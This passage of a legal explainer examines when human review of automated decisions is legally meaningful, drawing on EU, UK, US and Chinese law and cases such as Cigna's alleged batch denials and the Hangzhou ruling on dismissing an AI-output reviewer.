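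Systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or evaluate workers are generally high-risk under the AI Act, and according to National Law Review, this can be so even where a person formally makes the final decision. Marta's lender would therefore need to meet the Act's requirements even if she read every file properly. The travel insurer's system for settling luggage claims probably isn't high-risk, since the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but Article 22 may still apply to it.

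The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a separate law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An organisation that removes its reviewers in 2026 may therefore have to appoint and train overseers again in 2027.

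Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the way the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely on the system too much. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who could freely reject an AI's suggestions still largely followed its bias. Telling overseers about automation bias may satisfy the wording of Article 14 without helping them catch more errors.

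### Complaints about content moderation

The Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically but limits automation when users complain. Platforms other than the smallest must offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge a removal or an account suspension, and people who reported a post can challenge the platform's decision to leave it up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

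In the earlier example, where users contest 3,000 of a platform's 100,000 post removals, this rule applies to the 3,000 complaints. The platform could use software to sort them or suggest answers. The article doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each complaint, and "supervision" could mean less than reading every one. But if a manager only watched a dashboard while software rejected complaints, it would be hard to argue that the decisions were not solely automated.

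Qualified staff may have to know the language and context of a post, as the Berlin moderator did when she recognised videos that glorify eating disorders. A platform that dismisses its German-speaking moderators therefore still needs someone who can judge a complaint about a German joke. It could employ that person directly or through a contractor, and Article 20(6) does not give the previous moderators a right to keep their jobs.

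For workers on platforms such as Uber, the EU's Platform Work Directive adds separate rules on human oversight and review.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK no longer has a general prohibition on making significant decisions solely by automated means. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

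A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a solely automated decision is also significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

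An organisation still needs explicit consent to make a solely automated decision based on sensitive data, unless it can show that the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also can't make a significant decision without human involvement if its legal ground is a "recognised legitimate interest", meaning a purpose that the law has approved in advance as being in the public interest.

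The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) explains how the regulator would apply the test. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The review has to happen before the decision affects the person, while the reviewer can still change it.

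The ICO also expects this for every decision. Occasional spot checks don't count, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. This follows fairly directly from the Act, which refers to involvement in taking "a decision", not in running a system. The travel insurer's monthly audit of 300 claims may be an excellent way to find errors, but it wouldn't change the legal status of the other 6,700 claims that the AI settles. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision either.

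Two of the ICO's examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. In one, software reports that an employee has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which is meaningful involvement. In the other, a bank's software decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges it. That decision is solely automated, even if the bank has a good appeals process.

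The ICO distinguishes both from a fixed rule that involves no evaluation of the person, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. With such a rule, a person made the decision when writing it. This argument is risky for an organisation to use for its AI, since a system that estimates whether an applicant will repay is evaluating the applicant.

A UK organisation has more freedom to remove reviewers than one in the EU. If Marta's lender operated in the UK and used no sensitive data, it could admit that its refusals were solely automated and have people handle only requests and challenges. It would not need to show that automation was necessary for the loan contract. Nominal review would then be the worst choice, because the lender would pay Marta to approve files and still owe every applicant the same safeguards. The stricter conditions would still apply to the insurer's medical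 claims, because they involve health data.

The Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. When the police make a significant automated decision, they may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and is meaningfully involved in doing so. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision falls outside their rules on entirely automated processing if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a reviewer who never used that opportunity might be enough.

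The general test could still change. The government can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making was still a draft when its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* described it as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. The code isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

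The ICO has consistently said that involving a person doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules. It repeated this in a November 2026 report on advertising, which Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* summarises. Many organisations may already fall short of this standard. In its draft assessment of the guidance's impact, the ICO (2026) found evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

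### A checklist for existing reviewers

None of these laws sets a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of decisions that reviewers must change. An organisation has to show that its reviewers could change the outcome and seriously considered doing so.

| Question | What to check | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The reviewer understands the system and the subject, and can change the result without a manager's permission | Training, written authority, and the name of the person who decided each case |
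| With what information? | The reviewer sees the data behind the output, anything the affected person has said, and the system's known weaknesses | The documents available and those the reviewer opened |
| For how long? | The reviewer has time to read the case before the decision takes effect | Time spent, daily caseload, and when the decision took effect |
| How often do outcomes change? | Reviewers correct errors when they find them, and managers don't discourage it | Every change with a short reason, and the results of tests with seeded errors |

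The last row needs particular care. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers in 2019 to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding an AI. It also wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The ICO was right not to rely on agreement alone, since frequent agreement may only mean that the AI is usually right. A target for overrides would encourage false corrections, so the results of tests with seeded errors are better evidence of genuine assessment.

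Reasons should be specific enough to show what the reviewer considered. A reviewer could write "Reviewed and approved" without opening the file. A note such as "Income fell because of parental leave, employer confirms return in March, approved" takes perhaps twenty seconds to write, and someone who hadn't read the application could hardly have written it.

The organisation can check whether reviewers have enough time by asking several experienced people to decide a sample of cases without a deadline. If Marta's colleagues need eight minutes to consider a refused loan properly, her one minute per file will be difficult to defend, whatever authority her contract gives her. The lender would have to either give her far fewer files, or stop claiming that she makes the decisions and meet the legal conditions for fully automated ones.

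## Whether US law requires a human decision

The United States has no general rule like Article 22 of the GDPR. If Marta's lender operated there, federal law would require it to tell refused applicants the main reasons, but not to involve a person in the decision. Having a human reviewer changes the legal result only in particular areas, where the rule may come from a state statute, the Constitution, or a promise the organisation made to its customers.

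### Denials of medical care

The clearest requirements apply when health insurers refuse to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to help assess treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also ensure that the AI's assessment uses the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients.

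Insurers can still automate approvals, because the law protects patients from wrongful refusals. SB 1120 also sets no minimum time per case.

Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Texas prohibits using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's requirement is harder to satisfy with a signature alone, because it specifies what the doctor must do as well as who must do it.

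These state laws don't apply to every health plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Federal rules also largely replace state law for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance to older and disabled people. The Medicare Advantage rules themselves require a suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

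### Cigna and the medical director's signature

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, concerns what counts as a doctor's decision. Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare treatments with preset criteria. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises the patients' allegation that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject payment requests in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

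That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes per request would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. But the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each request for 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on a list of 1,000 requests before signing it has the same average.

The news organisation ProPublica reported these figures, citing documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

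Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument in March 2025. He found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He reached this conclusion even though he assumed that Cigna had discretion to interpret its own plans.

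The patients also relied on a California statute that allows only licensed professionals to issue denials based on medical necessity. The statute predates SB 1120 and doesn't mention AI. Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna replied that federal law on employee benefits overrides such state rules. That law exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd held that California's rule qualifies. He reasoned that the rule stops Californians from accepting a lower premium in return for letting something other than a licensed professional judge whether their treatment is necessary.

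The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna did anything wrong, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Drozd also dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves, with permission to try again, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Even if Cigna broke a promise about who would decide, the denials could still have been correct.

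Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx, at least for now, because they couldn't show that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for these three. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, did receive a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, although he says he learned what it meant from ProPublica's article in 2023. Because of the 2016 letter, his claim under state law came too late. To sue, patients in this position have to find out in time that a machine was involved, even though the insurer holds most of the records.

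The case is still far from a verdict, and the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, many of them selected by the kind of technology-assisted review that courts have accepted since 2012. In late October 2026, the patients plan to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

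### UnitedHealth and the promise of a clinician

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* also depends on what an insurer promised. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the central allegation is that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny care in violation of members' insurance agreements. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has said the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

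Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that UnitedHealth's plan materials told members that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. But because of the wording in the plan materials, it let the families pursue their claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and failed to act in good faith.

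The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, at least 0.18 percent of denials were wrong, but as with appeals against removed posts, the real error rate could be higher. The contract claim depends on whether a clinician made the decisions, which the court can decide without knowing that rate.

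UnitedHealth wanted to limit the early exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the cases of people named in the lawsuit. The court refused in September 2025 because it expected dividing the process into stages to cause delay, duplicated work and disputes over which requests belonged to which stage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories. Internal records may therefore show what clinicians did with the tool's estimates, which patients could not have observed.

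The two sides are now arguing about damages for a missing human decision. The families' *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one possible measure as the amount members overpaid for their plans because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct. Under that measure, a member might recover money even if her denial was medically correct, because she paid for a clinician's judgment and didn't receive it. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts can't second-guess insurance rates filed with regulators. No court has found that nH Predict replaced a clinician's judgment, and in May 2026 the court was still resetting the deadlines for evidence and class certification.

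### California's rules on hiring and firing

Employers in most of the United States may let software reject applicants, as long as the results don't break discrimination law. California goes further, with two sets of regulations that differ in how they treat human involvement.

The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover both software that makes an employment decision and software that helps a person make one, so an employer can't avoid them by adding a reviewer. The regulations forbid automated systems that have discriminatory effects based on disability or sex, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026). Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which should make it easier to find out what the software did.

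California's privacy regulations, by contrast, apply to automated decisions only when technology replaces a person or substantially replaces one. They cover important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it in the decision
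- analyses that output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test is close to the European and British tests of meaningful involvement, although the consequence of failing it is milder. A business whose reviewers fail the test may continue to automate, but it must tell people in advance, explain the decision on request, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

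On 30 September 2026, California's governor also signed a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. He had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in October 2025. The ban prevents the most extreme case, in which software fires someone and no person reviews the decision. Employers will still argue over how much a manager must do for a decision to count as human, as Cigna and its patients are arguing over how much a doctor must do.

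### Workday's argument that employers decide

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screen applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, which says that other people made the decisions. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, reports that on 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed the lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, to proceed. Workday must answer claims under California civil rights law and federal disability law, including the claim that its tools used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability.

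Workday says its software only evaluates qualifications, and the employer chooses. The same judge had accepted in 2024 that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it part of the hiring process. She noted that Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that nobody read that application, though it doesn't show what the software based the rejection on or what happened to his other applications.

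Montgomery argues that reviewers in such a system often have "agency without authority", because they see a recommendation without the reasoning behind it and have little practical chance to refuse. The hiring experiments described earlier make this plausible. But Montgomery's article is commentary, and Workday's customers may use the software in very different ways. Workday's account would be supported if an employer's recruiters open low-ranked applications and regularly interview some of those applicants. If most employers never look below a certain score, the software is in effect rejecting the applicants below it.

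Under the ruling, Workday cannot end the case early just by arguing that the employer decides, but the court did not find that Workday discriminated. The employer remains responsible for discriminatory hiring whether it built the software or bought it.

### What the Meta workers could not show

Mobley could point to a pattern of rejections, but employees who lose their jobs in a mass layoff may have no sign of how their employer chose them. Twenty-six current and former Meta employees asked a federal court in July 2026 to stop the company from completing their dismissals, which were among nearly 8,000 announced earlier in the year. The Reuters reporter Wiessner wrote that the case appeared to be the first to challenge a major American company's alleged use of AI in layoffs.

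The employees claim that Meta combined several AI systems to score and rank staff. According to a later Reuters report in The Standard (2026), these included a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, and a measure of how much people used AI tools. Someone on medical or family leave types nothing and uses no AI, so such scores could penalise people for taking leave. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* describes a woman who learned two days before giving birth that she was losing her job.

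Meta answered that people made all of the decisions. Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order on 17 July because the employees had no evidence to contradict the company. "They were not in the rooms where it happened," he wrote. He made a partial exception for four employees whose visas depended on their jobs, because a court or arbitrator can award lost pay later but can't easily restore immigration status. He told Meta to explain by 23 July why it had selected each of the four.

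Meta's defence is that people made the decisions and that AI played no part. The first claim could be true even if every manager had an AI-ranked list on the screen. Courthouse News' *No immediate relief for Meta workers claiming AI fired them* reports that Orrick relied on "unequivocal" statements by the company that it had not used AI in any way in these dismissals. Only the second claim, if true, would answer the allegation under California's civil rights regulations, because those also cover software that helps a person decide.

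On 24 August, the court held a further hearing on whether to preserve the employees' jobs while their claims were pending. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. He was giving his views at the hearing and did not find that Meta had left AI out of its decisions.

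Arbitration may bring out more evidence, but that evidence won't necessarily help other employees. The employees had signed agreements to resolve disputes individually and in private. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that someone who proved a system discriminatory would have no way to share this with other employees. The problem doesn't arise in Mobley because job applicants have no such agreement with Workday.

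An employer's records matter more than a general assurance that people made the decisions. If a manager wrote down why she selected each person, with the date and the documents she used, the employer can show that a person decided. If the only record is a spreadsheet sorted by score, the assurance will look weak to anyone who obtains the file.

### Files that nobody opened

In criminal cases, it can matter whether anyone at a private company looked at a file before the police did. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. Under the "private search" exception, police without a warrant may repeat a search that a private person has already made, but not go beyond it.

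In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software compared hashes (digital fingerprints computed from files) and found that four of Luke Wilson's email attachments matched images the company had previously identified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the match automatically, and no employee opened the attachments. A police officer then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

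The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, held that the officer had needed a warrant to open the attachments. Google's report gave him only a general label for the images, and by looking at them he learned what they showed. The government argued that a Google employee must have seen identical images at some point to classify them. The court replied that viewing someone else's copy was not a search of Wilson's files, and it overturned his conviction.

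Courts are split on this question. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open files without a warrant after a hash match. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the match made it virtually certain what the officer would see. A California appeals court upheld the search of Wilson's attachments in a separate state prosecution. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth Circuit that police needed a warrant, but let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

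The Sixth and Ninth Circuits disagree about whether a very reliable machine can substitute for a person looking at a file. The Sixth Circuit's view is sensible if the only purpose of looking is to find out what the file contains, since a good hash match leaves little doubt. The Ninth Circuit was protecting the owner's right not to have the state open his files without a warrant, a right that better software does not weaken.

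A platform that stops having moderators view matched files may therefore affect criminal investigations even if its error rate stays the same. In the Ninth Circuit, police who receive its reports will need a warrant before they open the files. Sparing moderators the images may be worth this extra step, because the match itself can help justify the warrant. But the platform has to tell the police accurately whether a person opened each file, and a general statement that it "reviews" reports isn't enough.

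### Michigan's fraud findings

The Constitution comes closest to requiring a human hearing in cases about public benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give people on welfare a chance to be heard by an impartial decision maker before it stops the payments they depend on. The ruling doesn't prohibit software from preparing the decision.

Michigan's MiDAS fraud detection system did take money from people before the agency had heard from them. The 93 percent rate of wrong findings cited earlier comes from an initial review of about 22,000 fully automated cases. A fuller review by the state gives a better comparison.

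| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The gap still doesn't measure what staff added, and "some human involvement" could mean very little. But nearly 10,000 people in the second row were falsely accused of fraud after an employee had taken part in their case, which matters to any agency that thinks a reviewer makes its system lawful.

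The people whose money the state had taken sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that the agency had not given them proper notice or a chance to respond before it seized their property. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. Having a reviewer approve each finding would not have cured the violation if the accused still had no chance to respond.

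Michigan has since changed its law so that the agency can't find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person meant to deceive. This requirement addresses the kind of error MiDAS made. Software can easily detect a mismatch between two income records, but judging whether someone lied or misread a form usually depends on hearing their explanation.

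### What the courts looked at

These cases come from different branches of law, and most have not reached a final judgment. The courts also looked at different facts.

| Case | What mattered to the court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | The promise of a medical director, a state statute and the alleged 1.2 seconds per request | Some claims continue, trial in 2027 |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Plan materials that said clinicians would decide | Contract claims continue |
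| *Mobley v. Workday* | The part the software played in rejecting applicants | Claims against the vendor continue |
| Meta layoffs | Whether the employees had evidence that AI was involved | Restraining order refused, injunction unlikely |
| *United States v. Wilson* | Whether an employee had opened the files | Police needed a warrant |
| *Bauserman* (MiDAS) | Notice and a chance to respond before the state took money | $20 million settlement |

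Time per case mattered in only one of them. Drozd used the 1.2 seconds to reject the idea that Cigna's doctors were overseeing the algorithm, but he didn't say how long would have been enough. The figure is so low that it gives little guidance to an insurer whose doctors spend two minutes on each case.

It is easier to prove whether someone opened the file, because software can log it. That question decided *Wilson*, and Cigna's patients rely on the claim that doctors never opened their files. A log can show that a review was nominal if nobody opened the file, but opening a file doesn't prove that the review was genuine.

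The courts have so far said least about who could change the result. Cigna's doctors presumably had the authority to refuse to sign a batch, but Drozd did not count this in the company's favor. The reviewer's authority is central to the legal test in Europe, and from 2027 it will be central for many American businesses under California's privacy regulations. Records that help a company defend its reviewers in Europe should also help it in California.

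If the travel insurer from the earlier examples sold policies in the United States, it should also check its own documents for promises of human review before changing its review layer. Suppose it promises in its policies that "our claims specialists decide every claim". The AI now settles 70 percent of claims alone, so the insurer would break that promise on each of those claims, even the ones the AI got right. It could change the wording in new policies, but it would have to keep a person deciding claims under the old ones until they expired.

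## Whether a reviewer can lawfully be dismissed when AI takes over part of the job

Even where an organisation is allowed to stop human review, it might not be free to dismiss the reviewers. Employment law is mainly concerned with whether the employer has an accepted reason to end the contract and has followed the right procedure. Countries differ on whether AI taking over the work is an accepted reason. The best-known case involves a man in Hangzhou, China, whose job was to check what an AI had written.

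### The Hangzhou case

Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, which draws on the court's published file, describes the case of a man whom the court identified only by his surname, Zhou. He became a quality assurance supervisor at a technology company in November 2022, on 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out answers that were illegal or violated someone's privacy.

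He had probably worked for the group much longer. World Journal's *「負責AI的主管被AI幹掉了」 杭州公司裁員 法院這樣判*, citing the newspaper Southern Weekly, reports that he joined in 2013. *从“人机之争”到“人机协作* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says he moved to a new subsidiary in November 2022.

In January 2025 the company offered Zhou an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month, a pay cut of 40 percent. He refused, and the company ended his contract with 311,695 yuan in compensation.

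Reports disagree about the reason the company gave Zhou. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) says the company cited the effect of AI on his role. World Journal reports that it cited a weaker economy and a smaller project team, and that Zhou learned about the AI only during arbitration. World Journal's account is more likely, because Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, which quotes Zhou's lawyer, also says he learned about it then.

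Zhou went to arbitration, which Chinese workers must normally do before they can sue. The panel found the dismissal unlawful. The company sued in a Hangzhou district court in August 2025 and lost. It appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the decision and published the case on 28 April 2026.

The courts awarded Zhou 261,695 yuan, which looks like less than the company had offered. It was almost certainly an addition to that sum. Chinese severance is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, a total that lawyers call N. An employer that dismisses someone lawfully without notice because circumstances have changed pays N plus one month, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully pays 2N. Taking one month's pay off the company's offer gives

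N = 311,695 − 25,000 = 286,695

Doubling this gives 573,390 yuan, and subtracting the 311,695 already paid leaves exactly 261,695. N is also about 11.5 months of Zhou's salary, which fits a start date in 2013 but not in 2022.

### Why adopting AI was not a "major change"

The company relied on Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law. To end a contract under this article, an employer must show that there was a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based, that the change made the contract impossible to perform, and that the two sides held real negotiations but failed to agree on new terms.

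The company failed on all three. Shi Guoqiang, the judge in charge of the appeal, explained that a major change means something like a merger or a transfer of assets, according to UDN's *工作遭AI取代真的發生了！金融科技陸企主管怒告公司 獲賠120萬元*. Zhou's employer chose to end his contract because AI was cheaper, not because it had closed a line of business or was trying to stem losses.

The company also had little evidence. World Journal reports that the district court judge, Zhang Qiang, criticised it for relying mainly on oral statements. It did not produce its restructuring plan or records of how the AI had replaced the post. On appeal, it submitted no new evidence and did not explain which posts it had cut.

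The transfer was unreasonable because the pay cut was so large. The new job was also a demotion from supervisor to ordinary employee. The ruling doesn't establish how large a pay cut would have been acceptable. According to etnet's *AI替代人類工作？* (2026), the court advised employers to try training first, avoid transfers with large pay cuts, and compensate people for any extra travel or housing costs a transfer causes.

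### How much of Zhou's work the AI did

The Tribune's *AI vs human jobs* describes Zhou's role as "partly automated", while Xinhua writes that language models took over his job. The company claimed that AI could do his checking, but no court found that AI had taken over all of it. The judges could hardly have measured how much it had taken over, because the company never supplied the records. UDN reports the court's view that AI had not yet developed far enough to substantially replace workers' jobs, but this is a general remark about the technology, not a finding about which of Zhou's tasks remained.

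The courts also did not decide whether Zhou's reviews were useful, so the ruling is not evidence that language models need human reviewers. Nobody seems to have shown the courts how many errors he caught, how many correct answers he wrongly changed, or how well the AI did the same checking. He would have won whether he was catching serious privacy violations that the AI now lets through or approving answers that needed no review, because the company had not proved a lawful reason to dismiss him.

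### Two other Chinese cases

In an earlier case from Beijing, AI had more clearly taken over the whole job. A man named Liu had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 his company switched to AI-led automated collection and closed his department. It dismissed him at the end of that year, citing a major change in circumstances.

The arbitration panel ruled for Liu, and the city's labour bureau published the decision as a model case on 26 December 2025. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* sets out the reasoning. A major change must be one that the two sides could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so expensive that insisting on them would be clearly unfair. Examples are natural disasters, and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. The company had adopted AI voluntarily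 to stay competitive, so it could not pass the normal risk of new technology on to Liu.

The Guangzhou courts looked more closely at the work that remained. A technology company had employed a graphic designer, Wei, for about three years when it decided that AI could do his work and abolished his post. The arbitration panel sided with the company, but two courts then ruled for Wei and awarded him just over 35,000 yuan in addition to what he had already received, according to Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026). Chinese newspapers covered the case in June and July 2026, though Sixth Tone dates a Guangzhou ruling about a graphic designer, probably the same one, to 2024.

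Wei's company had created a new post for designers who could handle whole projects. The company claimed to have offered it to him orally but had no proof, and Wei said he would have taken it. Xu (2026) reports in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* that the company discussed only severance with him and never trained him to design with AI. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, concluded that the company still needed his skills.

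Chen did not rule out AI as a justification for dismissal. Workers' Daily quotes her view that courts can't treat all such cases alike. They must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The job's function must also have disappeared for good, with no reasonable way to keep the person on through training or a transfer. An employer that chooses to install AI will rarely meet that standard, and it gets harder every year to show that the takeover was unforeseeable.

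### China has not banned these dismissals

In the Hangzhou case, the courts rejected one legal ground for dismissal on the evidence before them. Employers can still agree on a departure with the worker, let a fixed-term contract expire where the law allows it, or rely on another ground. Headlines about the ruling often suggest that Chinese companies may no longer replace people with AI. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) is more precise than most because "simply" narrows the claim.

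One of those other grounds, in Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law, lets an employer make mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if it has first changed people's contracts and still needs to cut staff. The article applies when an employer cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce. The employer must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. Zhou's company didn't use Article 41 and dismissed him individually. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, goes too far when it says judges ruled that AI does not justify mass layoffs.

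The Star also writes that employers remained responsible for keeping these workers on the payroll. But Zhou received money, not his job back. Under Chinese law, a worker whose dismissal was unlawful can ask for the job back if the contract can still be performed, or take 2N instead. When workers choose the money, the rule makes dismissal more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If Zhou's company saved his full salary and the AI cost nothing, the 311,695 yuan it first paid would equal about 12.5 months of savings. The award raised this to about 23 months. A company that expects to use the AI for many years might accept that cost.

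The ruling also doesn't bind other courts as a precedent can in English or American law. The Hangzhou court published it as a "typical case", which serves as guidance for judges and a warning to employers. In China's public database of judgments, Zhang and colleagues found only 12 disputes over AI replacing a job, although courts don't publish every judgment. By comparison, Hangzhou alone took on 12,359 labour disputes of all kinds in 2025.

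National rules may follow. In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced it would issue guidance on how AI affects employment, etnet reports. According to UDN, a member of the national legislature has proposed requiring larger companies to submit an employment impact report before replacing staff with AI on a large scale. The report would list the posts affected, the timetable and what would happen to the staff.

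### The same facts in other countries

The table compares the rules that would usually apply if Zhou's company had dismissed him elsewhere, with the same pay cut and lack of records. It covers permanent employees who have worked long enough to qualify for protection.

| Country | What the employer has to show | Whether partial automation can be enough | The likely weakness in the company's case |
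|---|---|---|---|
| China | A major change outside its control, a contract that can't be performed, and real negotiations | Rarely | It failed on all three |
| UK | Less need for employees to do work of a particular kind, and a fair process | Yes, if the work needs fewer people | No consultation about the real reason |
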